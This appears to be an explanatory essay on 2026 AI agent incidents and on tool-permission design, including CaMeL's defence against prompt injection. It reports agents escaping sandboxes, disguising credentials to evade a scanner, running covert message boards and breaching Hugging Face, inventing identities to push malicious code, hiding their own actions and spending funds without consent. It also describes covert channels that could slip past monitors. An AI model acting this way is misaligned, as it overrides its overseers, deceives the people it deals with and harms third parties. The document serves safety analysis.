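Causal graphs describe the incentives of an agent that maximises its reward, and a language model may not behave like one. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading models on six tasks. Incentives changed the models' behaviour when they were built into the task's structure, as in a bargaining game. In an inbox-sorting task, merely stating an incentive in the prompt was not enough, as the researchers had predicted. An experiment that only tells a model what it will be rewarded for may therefore be a poor test of whether removing a reward would change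 its behaviour.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, apply a similar distinction to influence on the model itself. They want a model's answers to respond to evidence but not to pressure, wording or prestige. Their method estimates what the model would have reported without pressure and uses that estimate as the reference for its actual report. They found separate internal controls for the model's answer, its confidence and its caveats, though the control for confidence was weaker. Here too the routes can overlap. When a doctor tells a model that she is certain of a diagnosis, her certainty pressures it to agree but is also evidence that she is right.

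## Agents that act through tool calls: the incidents of 2026

MONA and the other path-specific methods change what an agent earns reward for. Companies that run AI agents also limit what the agents can do, by using a program outside the model to decide which tool calls to carry out. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to report a bug:

1. The model writes a request that names a tool and fills in its fields, such as "post comment", "thread 12" and "Line 40 divides by zero".
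2. The outside program checks that the tool exists, that the fields make sense and that this agent may use it.
3. The program carries out the request, refuses it or asks a person for approval.
4. The program sends the result back to the model as text, and the model writes its next request.

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), many safety controls work on single actions, blocking disallowed ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. For example, if a model requests the deletion of every file on a computer and the program that runs its tool calls refuses, no files are deleted.

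### What two permitted tools can do

An agent might have only two tools, one for reading a code repository (a shared store of a program's source code) and one for posting comments there. It couldn't edit the code, send email or spend money.

The agent can still change the code by persuading someone else to. If it comments that a security check is redundant and the project's maintainer deletes the check, the program becomes less safe. Some projects also run software that responds to comments, for example by starting a test, so a comment can take effect before any person reads it. Another AI agent may treat the comment as an instruction. If the repository contains a password, a comment that quotes it reveals the password to everyone who can see the thread.

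An agent can send information out even through the reading tool, because the computer that stores the repository may log which files the agent opens. If there are 1,024 files, each choice of file can convey ten bits to anyone who sees the log.

The list of permitted tools is therefore much shorter than the list of permitted effects. Designers could make an agent choose its comments from an approved list, as a low-bandwidth oracle does, but the agent could then report only bugs that somebody had anticipated.

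### A result posted in the wrong place

In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During an evaluation, the model entered the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then made a public submission. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

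The submission bypassed the permitted interface. A Slack message with the same content would have used that interface and let OpenAI's staff decide whether to publish the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, and the number of steps fell from 3,030 in the first to 2,890 in the last. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic that another company was testing on the contest.

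In another task, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it contained a login credential, so the model disguised the credential. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own. The same difficulty arises when two oracles each supply a harmless half of a dangerous message.

OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it rated all the missed ones as low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop. The low rating was partly due to luck, because the command timed out before it ran.

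### A package service becomes a message board

That same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Each agent had to find a way into a piece of test software, retrieve a secret answer called a flag and submit it. This output is very narrow, since a reader learns little from a flag except that the agent has found it.

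OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach to a service that the agents had permission to use. They were supposed to have no internet access but needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them contact an internal service that downloaded the packages. In May, agents in training runs began leaving files on the service for one another. Within two weeks, one of them had found a way to make the service send requests to the rest of the internet.

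The activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again. Two days later an agent found Hugging Face logins that were publicly exposed online. Agents combined these with previously unknown software flaws to take control of servers and copy some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm led the company to the agents.

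The flags went through the permitted interface, while the stolen logins and the break-in bypassed it. The message board is harder to classify because the agents were allowed to contact the package service but not to use it to talk to one another. Their messages went through the permitted channel if it is defined as the connection to the service, but around it if it is defined as the packages. Armstrong's oracle with a message hidden in its pulses raised the same question. A control that checks only whether an agent may contact the service would allow both package requests and messages between agents.

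The agents were under pressure from very hard tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. But they had read about a public version of the test that also checked how an agent found its flag, and they kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so their efforts could not have improved their scores. Theoretical work on BoMAI raised this problem, since an agent plans with its own model of how it earns reward, and that model may be wrong.

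The persuasion experiments showed that text can influence people, and in this case messages also influenced other AI agents. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face lay outside its task. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused, and some left the message board because they considered the activity unethical.

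OpenAI did not apply all the safeguards of its public products to this test. It later found that using ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. It also calculates that its current monitor, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch other kinds of incidents.

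OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test. It has also isolated its sandboxes further. If staff can't establish that a severe alert is false within 30 minutes of its arrival, they are expected to pause the activity.

### The maintainer who refused the code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a different hacking test in July and deliberately gave its agents internet access. They needed it to download tools, and AISI wanted to know what they could do under realistic conditions. It also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The agents had to solve a challenge inside a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* gives these results:

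| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's attempt to add malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

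Nearly all of this went through the permitted interface. AISI had given the agents internet access, and none tried to break out of its sandbox. The agent did, however, get around some of GitHub's restrictions by using a network that hides where traffic comes from. That traffic set off AISI's alarm, which ordinary messages to the maintainer would not have triggered, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

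An agent with only a comment tool could not have submitted the code or created the false identities, but it could have put the same kind of pressure on the maintainer. It could also have reached other agents. One agent in the test left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

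AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour, including that nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the original run, and it began the attack in 83% of these replays, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of replays. Because the replays started partway through a run, 83% is not the chance that Mythos 5 would attack someone if it started the challenge from the beginning.

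To test whether better information would stop Mythos 5, AISI researchers also edited the summary of past actions it worked from to make clear that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead, or wrongly concluded that the person was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one.

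A warning in the instructions is therefore a poor substitute for a check in the outside program. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

### Mistaken access and ordinary web forms

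Sometimes the real interface is wider than the designers think. Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A list of permitted tools doesn't help in such a case, because it doesn't describe the system that was actually built.

Agents can also cause harm without breaking into a system. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a case from 18 July in which Anthropic asked its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in a form there saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Filling in a form was apparently the kind of action it was meant to take. The police system marked the tip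 as spam, so no detective received it.

By mid-October, OpenAI's public reporting page listed 19 incidents, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it without the owner's consent to pay for something its task required. In another, a model got past a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. A second AI model scoring the answers marked some as correct and did not consistently report how the first model had obtained them. A scorer that looks only at the final answer can reward an agent for going around its designated channel.

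### Permissions that follow the data

A more precise permission would depend on what a request contains as well as on which tool it names. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, present a system of this kind called CaMeL. It protects against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page in the hope that an AI agent will read and obey them. CaMeL divides the work:

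1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. It never reads the emails, files or web pages that the program will handle.
2. A second model reads that outside text and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address. It can't call any tools.
3. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It labels every piece of data with its source and with who may see it, and anything calculated from that data inherits the labels.
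4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

The agent that reads code and posts comments would keep both tools, but the interpreter would treat its comments differently:

| What the comment contains | Source | Where it would appear | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The location of a bug | Public code | Public thread | Allow |
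| A customer's address | Private file | Staff thread | Allow |
| A customer's address | Private file | Public thread | Block |

If a bug report contains a hidden instruction to post the customer's address publicly, the instruction cannot add a step to the program, because the first model never reads the report. The labels protect against a subtler attack. For example, a user asks the agent to send a confidential contract to a client whose email address is in shared notes, but an attacker has replaced that address with his own. The program's steps are still correct, but the address is wrong. Its label records that it came from notes that outsiders can edit, so the policy can stop the message.

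Debenedetti and colleagues tested the CaMeL defence on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

Some tasks are difficult for CaMeL because the right steps depend on text that the first model isn't allowed to read. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the agent has to take instructions from a document. In the NanoGPT contest, the user's request mentioned only Slack, so a program based on that request would have posted only to Slack, whatever the contest's instructions recommended. But an entrant also has to follow the contest's rules, and somebody would have to decide which of them the agent should obey.

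The guarantee also depends on the policy, which somebody has to write. If the policy asks for approval too often, users may start clicking "yes" without reading. Small leaks can also remain. If a program makes a second request only when a private number is large, anyone who can count the requests learns something about the number. Lampson described this kind of covert channel in the 1970s.

CaMeL mainly defends against hostile text from outside, but in July 2026 the models found forbidden routes without an attacker's help. The interpreter's checks would still apply to a model that wrote a harmful program itself, but only if the interpreter had no flaws the model could exploit. The agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped through flaws in software that OpenAI had trusted to contain them.

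Tracking data also does not establish whether a statement is true. If a bug report falsely claims that a fault has been repaired, the agent can summarise it accurately and mislead the user. Tracking also does not stop a permitted message from persuading its reader. A comment that urges a maintainer to delete a security check may contain only public information and appear in a public thread, so it passes every label check. The policy could require a person to approve each message to a stranger, but that person would have to judge whether the advice was sound. Without that approval step, the maintainer has to decide, as happened in AISI's test.
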